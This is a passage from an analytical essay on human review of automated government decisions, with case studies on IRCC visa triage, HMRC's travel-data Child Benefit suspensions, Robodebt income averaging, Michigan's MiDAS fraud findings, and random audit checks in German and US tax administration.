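These refinements make the routing more realistic for a busy office, but they don't solve the problem of the wrong record. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that the training examples carry correct labels and observed expert answers, and that the mix of cases stays the same after deployment. An agency's files may not have correct labels, because a wrong approval that nobody discovered counts as correct. The software would learn to treat such claims as safe to decide without a person. A system that learns from its own referrals also gets no human feedback on the cases it keeps, the same gap that distorts fraud models.

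The choice of software should also depend on the reviewer. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) prove that an organisation can pick the wrong algorithm if it ignores how its staff will change the results, even when staff may change only a small fraction of the recommendations. Suppose one program makes 1,000 errors, nearly all caused by wrong records, and an official can find and correct 100 of them. Another program makes 1,200 errors, and she can find and correct 600. The first program is more accurate alone, but after her review it leaves 900 errors and the second leaves 600. Tschiatschek and colleagues add that a reviewer may, deliberately or through unconscious bias, use information the algorithm lacks, so extra information does not always improve the decision.

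### Automating only favourable decisions

An agency can also let software approve cases but never refuse them, as the Finnish land survey does. IRCC has done this with visitor visa applications from China and India since 2018 and from all other countries since January 2022, according to its briefing for the minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026).

The tool sends complex applications to an officer for a full review and automatically approves the eligibility of routine ones, as IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains. An officer still checks every visitor visa applicant's admissibility, which covers security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. During this check, the officer can overturn the automatic approval. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports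 that the system makes eligibility assessments of routine applications 87 percent faster. In two other programmes, for electronic travel authorisations and emergency travel from Ukraine, software alone approves some applications, as IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* shows.

The design protects applicants from a refusal that no person has considered. IRCC also tries to keep the software from influencing officers indirectly. Officers see neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis, according to the department's impact assessment, which is cited in *Is This Not Enough?*, a study of the visa system by Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026). They may still guess how the system sorted an application. Government data scientists who examined a similar tool for work permits warned that officers who knew of an automatic approval might be less strict in the rest of their assessment.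 In its reply, included in the *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, IRCC also acknowledged the opposite risk, that officers might more often refuse applications that were not automatically approved. It teaches officers that the lack of an automatic approval is no reason to refuse.

However, sending a possible refusal to an official doesn't give that official better data. If 500 of the 800 wrong claims that pass the input check have records that make an ineligible claimant look eligible, and the other 300 have records that do the reverse, the software approves the 500 and officials review the 300. With independent information, the officials catch half of the errors they review, so 150 people lose a benefit they were due. If the officials see only the same wrong records, 270 people lose it. The 500 mistaken approvals remain in both cases.

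These approvals are hard to discover because people seldom appeal a decision in their favour. They can also make later errors more likely, because IRCC may treat an application as simple if the applicant was approved to visit Canada in the past ten years. Some of the tool's rules come from machine learning on earlier files and estimate whether an officer would approve a similar application, so they can reproduce officers' mistakes.

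IRCC sends some automatic approvals to full human review, but does not specify the percentage. For the work permit tool, staff fully assess a random sample twice a week. These samples reveal cases where the tool and an officer disagree. A false document that would lead both to approve an application goes undetected unless the officer verifies it with the supposed issuer.

An agency may not act on an error even after it is detected. Three investigations found 800 study permits, issued between 2018 and 2023, whose holders had used fraudulent documents or misrepresented information. According to the Auditor General's testimony in the CBSA briefing, IRCC did not follow up on any of the 800 cases. Most of the holders applied for other immigration permits, and IRCC approved more than half of those applications. The 800 study permits did not come from the automated visa tool.

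Applicants whom the software does not approve may also have to wait longer. The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) examined a similar tool for people sponsored by a spouse or partner in Canada. Applications whose eligibility was approved automatically took 7.7 months on average, and the others took 9.5. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to manual processing, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. IRCC had planned to use the saved officer time for manual cases, but it did not monitor whether waiting times fell for everyone.

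IRCC answered in *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023) that the tool puts no application on hold and that manual cases often need more work, for example because they involve children or unfamiliar foreign documents. That may explain part of the difference, but the Auditor General found that IRCC had not examined how much of it.

The word "favourable" describes a visa decision better than a benefit decision, because a benefits agency sets an amount as well as approving or refusing the claim. Most of the wrong incomes that auditors found in old Swedish parental benefit records were too low. Software that automated only approvals would still underpay those parents.

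## Official investigations of decisions made on bad data

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. It checks a claim at the start but may then have no contact with the parent until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates can keep receiving money for years. In 2025 HMRC used travel records to try to find such families, and stopped payments to thousands of parents who still lived in the UK. The fullest account is the UK National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

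### Travel records with missing journeys

Airlines send passenger details to the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, before each flight. The Home Office matched these details with HMRC's list of claimants and returned the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its data on arrivals. HMRC therefore had to infer long absences from airline records alone.

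That inference can be wrong about either the departure or the return. Some parents booked a flight but never took it. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others flew out but came home by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel or across the land border from Ireland, which the airline data did not cover. HMRC knew about such gaps, and the Home Office had advised it not to judge residence from the travel data alone.

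HMRC first tried the method between March and December 2024, on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Before HMRC contacted anyone, experienced compliance staff looked for each claimant in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If the person had evidently kept a UK job during or after the supposed absence, staff dropped the case and the payments continued. This input check removed 527 people, 12 percent of the matches. It required judgement, since a PAYE entry may be a pension, wages may have gaps, and a company director's pay is weaker evidence of living in the UK. It also could not clear self-employed parents, because PAYE does not cover them.

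HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of the remaining cases, immediately suspended the payments and asked for proof of residence. It found 61 percent of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and saw the result as support for immediate suspension. The other 1,411 claimants had lost their payments while entitled to them, even with the payroll check in place.

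### How the payroll check moved to the end

HMRC had planned to staff the full rollout with people from its tax credits work, who had compliance experience, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided to move the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, because HMRC considered it too complicated for inexperienced staff to do at the start. No single senior official was accountable for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the change. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told MPs in January 2026 that the purpose of the change was "to streamline the process", according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). HMRC told the auditors that staffing was the main reason.

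A payroll record contains the same information at the end of an enquiry as at the start, but by the end the parent has already gone without the money. Moving the check to the end kept it in the process on paper, but it no longer protected anyone from having their payments suspended.

HMRC also told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end claims. Staff made each suspension decision by hand, following guidance, but they no longer received the payroll evidence before stopping a payment.

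The rollout began in August 2025 with a few hundred enquiries a week. By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments immediately in every case. Parents had a month to send return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor. Those who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC had not tested this letter, which it believes most of the parents received.

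HMRC counted ineligible claims and money saved, but did not directly measure what happened to eligible parents. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. The warning was an increase in calls from the affected parents, from about 400 in the week of 22 September to about 3,200 in the week of 27 October. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week.

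At the end of that month HMRC stopped opening cases. It trained the new staff to do a simplified payroll check, which led it to reinstate 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. It also apologised, gave parents four more weeks to reply and let them confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. The new staff were able to learn the simplified check within weeks, which suggests that HMRC could have kept some version of the payroll check at the start. However, HMRC considers the simplified check less robust than the original and more favourable to claimants.

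When HMRC resumed in March 2026, it capped new cases at 50 a week and had a separate team check how staff handled each one. It raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. HMRC again began with the payroll check, and its travel data now included ferries and the Channel Tunnel. It excluded Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland and claims for children born after the supposed absence. Parents now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it decides. The extra time gives some protection to self-employed parents whom a payroll check cannot clear, though it does not improve the data.

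### What the missing check explains

The auditors compared the pilot with the first rollout by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including the people whom payroll records cleared.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible through an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
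| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Moving the PAYE check later would not by itself explain the fall from 54 to 38 percent, because both columns include the people cleared through PAYE. The timing does affect whether an eligible parent loses money before HMRC clears her.

Several other things changed at about the same time, and the totals do not show how much each one affected the percentage. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. A longer search can pick up old absences, including some from before the child was born. HMRC attributes the lower percentage to telephone confirmation, and the auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some ineligible parents may have kept their benefit. The simplified payroll check may have had the same effect. The long form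 could have raised the percentage if it discouraged eligible parents from replying, because HMRC ends the claims of people who do not respond.

The figures do give a rough idea of how much the payroll check helped. In the pilot, it cleared 527 of the 1,938 people who turned out to be eligible, or 27 percent. The later version cleared 5,327 of 14,156, or 38 percent. If HMRC had run the check first in the rollout, with a success rate in that range, between 3,800 and 5,300 eligible parents would have kept their payments. Another 8,800 to 10,300 would still have lost theirs. These numbers are approximate, partly because HMRC could not fully separate the cases settled by payroll records from those settled by parents' evidence. The minister Dan Tomlinson explained this in a parliamentary answer (Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*). Even so, suspending payments immediately seems to have done more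 harm than leaving out the check, and HMRC had also suspended payments immediately in the pilot.

The gap in the Irish data affected few people, but it affected them severely. Marks (2026), in a letter to the Treasury Committee, reports that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland residents under enquiry (90 percent) were eligible. Excluding them would lower the eligible share of all closed cases only from about 61 to 60 percent. The pilot had included perhaps 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which another HMRC official told the committee may have been too few to reveal the problem. A random sample large enough to measure the average can still contain very few people from a small group with an unusual problem.

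### Why the published error rates disagree

In November 2025, the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reported that, according to HMRC, about 15 percent of parents had been confirmed as eligible. Two months later, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported an HMRC figure of 71 percent. HMRC's figure fell to about 60 percent in March.

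| Position at | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, as later revised | Ineligible share of closed cases, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 8% |
| February 2026 | – | 13,700 | 41% |
| July 2026 | – | 14,400 | 39% |

The non-compliance rate changed mostly because of the order in which HMRC closed cases. Parents who still lived in the UK had good reason to reply quickly, and HMRC could clear many of them using payroll records. Cases without a reply stayed open for months. Between December and February, the number of claimants found ineligible rose from 1,000 to 9,600. At the January hearing, when HMRC had confirmed just under 5 percent as non-compliant, the committee's chair took this to mean only 5 percent of the claims were fraudulent. Marks answered that the figure would probably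 settle between 30 and 50 percent, and it did.

HMRC had also miscounted. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of Marks's March letter, says the early figures included people whose risk HMRC had assessed without ever opening an enquiry into them. After this correction, the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), which invited evidence for an inquiry until 3 July, still gave the January figure of over 70 percent. In March, the committee had concluded in a wider report that the government was not doing enough to assure the public that it uses data analytics against fraud appropriately.

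Some of the differences come only from using different denominators. The pilot's ineligibility rate is 61 percent of enquiries but 54 percent of matches investigated. "Ineligible" covers people who made honest mistakes and people who never answered, some of whom may have missed the letter, as well as those who committed fraud. The Detail reports that about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal.

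The results of the second rollout are at the same early stage. By 27 July 2026 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the parent ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. That share will rise if cases in which the parent does not reply again close last. Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million once forecast. HMRC proposes to make up some of the difference by searching a longer period of travel, much as it did by accident in 2025, but with a safeguard against counting absences from before the parent's award.

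### Robodebt and the averaging error

Australia's Robodebt scheme created false debts from accurate records. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the annual pay employers had reported to the tax office. Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme and reported her findings in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

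A mismatch between the two records was only a reason to investigate further, because the law set benefits by the fortnight and the tax record gave a total for a longer period. Before the scheme, a compliance officer would normally ask the claimant for the actual fortnightly pay, or use the department's legal powers to get it from the employer. Officers sometimes averaged income across fortnights, but on a much smaller scale than under Robodebt. Under Robodebt, the department stopped routinely asking employers and left claimants to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. If claimants did not supply it, the department divided the total in the tax record evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

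Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, 2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and nothing in the second half. Dividing 26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights gives her an income of 1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. In a simplified scheme, the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight. A claimant can earn 100 without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents until nothing is left. At an income of 1,000, the benefit is 150.

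| How the 26,000 dollars arrived | When she claimed | Correct benefit | Benefit after averaging | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 every fortnight | All year | 3,900 | 3,900 | 0 |
| 800 and 1,200 by turns | All year | 3,900 | 3,900 | 0 |
| 2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | All year | 7,800 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | Only the 13 without earnings | 7,800 | 1,950 | 5,850 |

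Averaging causes no error in the first two rows, which may be why it looks reasonable. Moderate rises and falls in wages cancel out because each dollar more or less changes the benefit by the same 50 cents. They stop cancelling out once wages are high enough to reduce the benefit to zero, because further earnings can't reduce it any more. In the last row, the software also assigns wages to a period when the woman had no job. People who move in and out of work are especially exposed to both errors, and they are also likely to need benefits.

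The tax record is correct and current in all four rows, so checking the annual total would find no error, and an official who had only that total could not tell the rows apart. In the scheme's first year, officers handled cases manually and also used averages. The department moved the process online in 2016. After public criticism in early 2017, it made staff easier to reach but continued averaging until November 2019. A payslip for the right fortnight would have prevented the false debts, but the scheme had stopped officials from routinely looking for one.

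When Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed debts of at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without officials

Unlike these two investigations, a review in Michigan compares decisions made with and without human involvement. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which looked for conflicts between claimants' records and those of employers. The federal appeals court described it in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS could spread a person's earnings over weeks in which he had not worked, the same error as in Australia. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer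 used. If he did not answer within ten days, the system could find him guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty was four times the overpayment, on top of repayment.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results.

| | Software alone | Some human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
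| Share that were wrong | 85% | 44% |
| Wrong findings, approximately | 34,200 | 9,900 |

An earlier review of 22,427 fully automated fraud findings had put the error rate higher, at 93 percent. On either figure, fraud findings with some human involvement were wrong about half as often, but this still meant more than four in ten were wrong.

The review covered only cases that ended in a finding of fraud and left out everyone whom an official had cleared, so its error rate does not show that officials halved the errors. Suppose that MiDAS flags 100 people, 85 of them innocent, and that officials uphold all 15 justified accusations. If 44 percent of the fraud findings are wrong, officials must also have upheld the accusations against about 12 innocent people. They would then have cleared the other 73 of the 85, far more than half.

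The 44 percent error rate could also arise if officials cleared nobody. The agency did not assign cases to people and software at random, and the cases that reached a person may have been different from the start, for example because the claimant had answered the questionnaire. If 44 of every 100 people in that group were innocent and officials approved every accusation, 44 percent of the findings would be wrong. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how many accusations the officials rejected and what they did in each case, since "some human involvement" could describe a telephone call to an employer or a click.

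All three agencies shifted part of the checking to the claimant and then acted when the claimant did not reply. HMRC ended the benefit, the Australian department averaged the income, and MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. A missing reply does not confirm that the original record is correct. The claimant may have emigrated or have something to hide, but the letter may also have gone to an old address, or a former employer may no longer have the payslips.

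### What investigators can and cannot establish

Official investigations are good at reconstructing how a failure happened and who was responsible. Two of them uncovered facts that published statistics would not have revealed. The National Audit Office traced thousands of suspended payments to a workshop in May 2025 and a shortage of experienced staff. Holmes, who could compel witnesses and documents, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law.

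Investigators depend on what the agency recorded. The British auditors worked with HMRC's unaudited management data and did not examine individual claims. HMRC could not tell them the average time parents had waited for their payments to resume.

These cases also do not show how often hybrid arrangements fail, because the inquiries followed public complaints, press reports or lawsuits. Three scandals would lead to much the same three reports whether a hundred agencies had dropped an input check or only four had. When an agency's officials catch the bad records, nobody has a reason to investigate.

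The selection also favours errors that people complain about. Parents who lose a benefit telephone the agency, and people accused of fraud hire lawyers. Wrong approvals seldom lead to complaints, so a hybrid can make thousands of them for years without an inquiry.

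## Random manual checks in automated tax administration

Unless an agency looks for errors, it finds only those that people complain about. German tax law allows automation only if the agency looks for the others. The Taxation Modernization Act, the subject of *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, came into force on 1 January 2017 and regulates assessments that software issues without an official reading the return.

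*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the Rhineland-Palatinate state audit office (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), describes how software selects which income tax returns go to an official. A filter checks each return for signs of risk, such as a type of income or expense that the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure far from last year's. If it finds none, the software can issue the assessment. Otherwise it sends the return to an official with "hints" about what to check, and the official normally deals only with those points. In Bavaria, 37 percent of the nearly 5.3 million returns handled in 2020 produced no hints, according to the state audit office's annual report (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, *Jahresbericht 2022*, 2022). The share was 51 percent for people with only wages, pensions or investment income, and 17 percent for the rest, mainly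 businesses, the self-employed and landlords.

### The four conditions

Section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code sets four minimum conditions for this kind of risk software.

1. The system must select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full. This protects against risks that the filter has no rule for. It also means that a taxpayer who has learned how to avoid hints may still face a check.
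2. Officials must examine the cases that the filter flags. Otherwise an office short of staff could simply let them through.
3. Officials must be able to pick cases for full examination themselves. They may know something about a taxpayer that the filter's data do not include.
4. The authorities must regularly review whether the system meets its objectives, since a rule or threshold that once worked may no longer do so.

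The fourth condition depends on the first, because only cases examined independently of the filter can show what it misses.

Officials seem to use their power under the third condition unevenly. In Bavaria they can put a taxpayer in a high-risk class or mark a subject for checking, which stops the software from finishing the case alone. The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof looked at 88 people who had been under investigation for tax offences until 2019. Officials had put three in the high-risk class and marked a subject for another four. Five were in the low-risk class, for which the filter is more lenient.

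Officials in Rhineland-Palatinate seldom revise these classes. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) found that they changed the class in 102 of the 1,906 assessments in which they had to review it. The state tax office replied that a taxpayer's trustworthiness rarely changes. That may be true, but officials do not have to record a review that leaves the class unchanged, so the office cannot tell whether they carried out the review.

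The authorities must also keep details of the software secret if publishing them could endanger lawful and uniform taxation. Before the law passed, Lutter and Kreth (2015), two tax judges writing for their professional associations, argued that this secrecy, together with other parts of the reform, would shift too much power from the legislature to the executive. Secrecy makes it harder for taxpayers to stay just below a threshold. It also makes the audit offices especially important, because they can compare the rules with the files.

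### How many random checks are enough

The law requires a "sufficient" number of random cases without giving a figure. If a share *p* of all cases is wrong and officials examine *n* cases chosen at random, the probability that at least one wrong case is among them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of cases that are wrong | Random checks | Probability of at least one wrong case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
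| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, an agency needs to check about 3/*p* randomly chosen cases, where *p* is the error rate. By the same rule, if 300 thorough checks find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent, though not necessarily zero.

The total number of cases hardly affects how many checks are needed, as long as it is much larger than the sample. A town with 20,000 returns needs almost as many checks as a state with five million. Checking a fixed percentage of returns can therefore leave a small office with too few checks. At 2 percent, an office with 5,000 returns would check only 100.

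Measuring how common an error is takes far more checks than finding one example. If officials find three wrong cases in 300, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.2 and 2.9 percent. Estimating a rate of 1 percent to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 checks.

Rhineland-Palatinate had plenty of random cases by this standard. The state tax office initially set the share of returns randomly selected for manual checks at 3 percent, then lowered it to 2 percent, the figure in other states, from the 2018 assessment year. Its tax offices make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year. If the 2 percent applies to all of them, officials examine about 26,000 random cases. With that many, there is a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of an error that affects one return in 9,000. Even a group making up 1 percent of taxpayers would account for about 260 of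 the cases.

### How thoroughly officials examined the random cases

The formula assumes that an official who opens a wrong case recognises the error. German law supports this assumption by requiring a full examination, and the state tax office told its staff not to stop at the software's hints. But the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz checked 488 random cases from four tax offices and found that officials had examined them no more thoroughly than cases in which they only had to work through the hints.

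The auditors found defects in 293 of the 488 cases, or 60 percent. A defect could be a failure to establish the facts, so this is not the share of wrong tax bills. The errors they could quantify had lowered the tax by a net €175,000, about €360 per case examined. Officials had also failed to properly examine another €2.1 million in income, deductions and other amounts that affected the tax.

Officials had taken steps to establish the facts in only one case in five. They had skipped even simple checks of doubtful entries, such as the distance between home and work or the number of days a person had commuted. German taxpayers now mostly keep their receipts instead of sending them in, so an official who doesn't ask for evidence has little more information than the software used.

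A larger sample does not solve this problem. Suppose 1 percent of returns contain a false figure that only a receipt would reveal, and officials ask for receipts in a random fifth of their checks. Then 300 checks are only as likely to find an error as 60 checks that all include receipts, and the probability of finding at least one falls from 95 to 45 percent. With 26,000 checks, officials would certainly find some errors, but they would record an error rate of about 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent. The large sample would make this estimate precise but not correct, and the authority would conclude that its filter worked five times better than it did.

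In almost 40 percent of the cases the auditors examined, the tax offices had recorded the taxpayer's declaration incorrectly, often by entering it under the wrong code. Officials had also changed figures without marking the change. Working groups of the federal and state governments use data mainly from random cases to decide how to adjust the filter nationwide, so poor checks in one state can affect the rules in every state. The state tax office relied chiefly on the average extra tax that random checks brought in. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz objected that an average does not show why officials changed an assessment, which the working groups need to know to write a better rule.

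The auditors wanted written standards that would bar officials from skipping items below a minimum amount or accepting an entry merely because it is "credible and plausible", and would require them to request the necessary documents and record their reasoning. They also wanted section heads to countersign random cases. The state tax office agreed to review its instructions but rejected the countersignature because it did not fit a nationwide plan for signing rights. It added that most of the cases predated a round of training, and that officials had since changed more of the random cases they checked. The increase is a good sign, but it doesn't show how many errors officials still miss.

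### Bavaria's response to the same problem

In Bavaria, the tax administration's own inspectors criticised the handling of 34 percent of 349 random cases between 2018 and 2020. The state's auditors came across another 20 random cases while examining deductions for supporting relatives, and found fault with 16. Those 20 are weak evidence about random cases in general, because they all involved one kind of deduction.

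Bavarian instructions told officials to examine random cases intensively but let them decide how far to investigate, taking cost into account. An official with many flagged returns to check has reason to spend little time on a random one that looks normal. The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof concluded that attempts to improve the checks by raising officials' awareness had failed. It also found that the tax administration did not record how much extra tax the hints produced, and that its review of the software did not meet the fourth condition in section 88(5). The finance ministry replied that the states continuously evaluated and improved the system.

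The auditors recommended considering special teams like those in North Rhine-Westphalia, where some tax offices give random cases to quality-assurance units and a second person looks at each one. The evidence for these units is limited. A working group's annual report described their checks as meticulous and useful for adjusting the filter, but this description does not compare them with checks in ordinary offices.

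According to Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the ministry decided against the teams in November 2022, on the grounds that no evidence from across the states showed that they improved quality. The auditors answered that such evidence could hardly exist when only one state had such teams. On 21 June 2023, the state parliament's budget committee asked the government to report by the end of November 2024 on concrete measures to improve the handling of random cases.

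In November 2024, the ministry replied that it had discussed the subject in detail at a managers' conference and in training courses to make the tax offices more aware of it. The auditors accepted that the ministry had largely met their concerns, and the committee took note. Yet the auditors had called a similar remedy a failure in 2022, and the ministry's reported answer includes no new figure for the share of random cases with defects. Repeating the earlier inspections would show whether the training had worked.

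### Random audits in the United States

The IRS runs its random audits through a separate programme, the National Research Program. Examiners go through the selected returns almost line by line, whereas enforcement audits concentrate on particular issues in returns that look risky. The IRS uses the random audits to train one of its risk formulas and to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time.

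The programme began after a long gap in measuring compliance. In 2002 the IRS's latest compliance data still came from 1988 returns. *Tax Administration* (2002), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported the IRS's concern that it had become worse at choosing which returns to audit as a result, which could mean unnecessary audits of people who had paid correctly.

For 2001 the IRS sampled about 45,000 returns. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) shows that the sample stayed between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015 and fell to 3,400 in 2016. The IRS attributes the cut to declining resources, and officials expect to sample about 4,000 returns a year from now on. If a mistake occurs in one return in a thousand, a simple random sample of 4,000 would almost certainly include it, but would contain only about four examples, too few to estimate how much money is involved.

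American examiners also miss a great deal, even in these in-depth audits. The IRS compares examiners who have audited similar returns and estimates what the best of them would have found in every case. For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The true figure could be higher if every examiner misses some kinds of evasion, or lower if the examiners who report the most are sometimes wrong. The adjustment is harder to make with a smaller sample, because each examiner generally must have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income.

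Outside information strongly affects how accurately people report their income. GAO cites IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1 percent of income that employers, banks or others also report in substantial detail, and about 55 percent of income with little or no such reporting. An examiner who audits a self-employed plumber has fewer independent records to consult, and the adjustment for missed income is especially large in such cases.

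### Combining random and targeted audits

The simulation by Henderson and colleagues, a team that included IRS staff, also tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure the tax gap. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014. Examiners had already audited every return, so the researchers knew what any selection would have found. For each year, their algorithms selected from 80 percent of the returns, using 500 pieces of information about each, and the researchers repeated the test 20 times with different subsets.

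Their weighted method, adaptive bin sampling, has four steps:

1. A model trained on earlier results predicts the underpayment on each return.
2. The method sorts the returns into groups, or bins, with similar predictions.
3. For each audit it draws a bin, with better odds for the riskier bins, and then picks a return from that bin at random.
4. Once the results arrive, it divides each one by that return's chance of selection.

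The agency can adjust how strongly the draw favours risky bins, and can guarantee every bin a minimum chance of being drawn. The table compares two settings of the method with fully random selection and with greedy selection of the highest predictions. Bias is how far off the estimates of average underpayment were across all the runs. Spread is the standard deviation of the individual estimates.

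| Selection method | Underpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Adaptive, first setting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive, second setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |

The adaptive method found more than three times as much money as random selection, and its estimates were right on average but less precise. Since the spread of an estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, the first setting would need more than four times as many audits as a random sample to be equally precise, and the second nearly three times as many. Those audits would also bring in far more revenue, so an agency might still prefer them.

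The test replayed old audits, so it could not show how taxpayers would react to a new selection method, and it counted only the underpayments that examiners had found. The correction in step 4 also requires the full underpayment on each selected return, which an enforcement audit of one or two issues does not supply. After a merger, the IRS would have to broaden many of those audits, and each would take longer.

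The IRS has since changed how it draws the research sample. For 2019 it selected 4,000 returns by its traditional method and 4,000 with the help of AI. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports about 1,500 returns for 2020, all chosen with AI, and 4,000 for 2021 from two different AI samples. Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating their research and related work into its selection methods, but the research sample has remained a separate programme.

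The IRS has also not finished testing the new selection method. By August 2025, it had documented how its sampling models work but had paused development of a process for validating them because of competing priorities, according to the list of recommendations published with GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). On the enforcement side, TIGTA (2025), the inspector general for US tax administration, recommended that the IRS use examination results to monitor and refine its AI models for choosing cases. If those results come only from cases that the models selected, the IRS will also need random audits to avoid the distortion that selective records cause.

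### The burden on compliant taxpayers

A random audit can take up an honest person's time and money and cause worry without recovering any tax. In the replay by Henderson and colleagues, about 319 of 600 audits a year would have changed the tax by less than $200 or not at all under random selection, compared with about 226 under the adaptive method's first setting. Henderson and colleagues also cite work suggesting that such audits can make people less compliant afterwards. As the methods found more money, they tended to select people with higher incomes, which moved some of the burden away from poorer taxpayers.

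However, giving up random audits would not spare honest taxpayers. In 2002, the IRS worried that old data was sending its targeted audits to the wrong people. A few thousand random audits can prevent a larger number of mistaken ones if the agency uses the results to improve its targeting. Otherwise, they burden taxpayers without any benefit. The German findings are troubling because superficial checks, though they bother taxpayers very little, yield almost nothing that could improve the filter.

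If an agency checks 2 percent of returns at random, someone who files every year can expect a check about every 50 years. The burden also depends on how the agency carries out the check. GAO's *Tax Administration* describes how examiners in the first round of the American programme gathered what the IRS and third parties already knew about a return before deciding whether to audit it. This spares people an audit when the records confirm their figures, but it cannot reveal income that nobody else has reported. A benefits agency could do the same and keep paying while it checks, instead of suspending the money first as HMRC did with Child Benefit.

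## How caseworkers treat faulty risk scores in daily work

Random manual checks can measure how often decisions are wrong, but not how officials react when software gives them a wrong recommendation. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study that reaction in ordinary work. From August 2016 to December 2017, child welfare staff there often saw miscalculated risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones and examined the staff's decisions.

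### The hotline and the missing history

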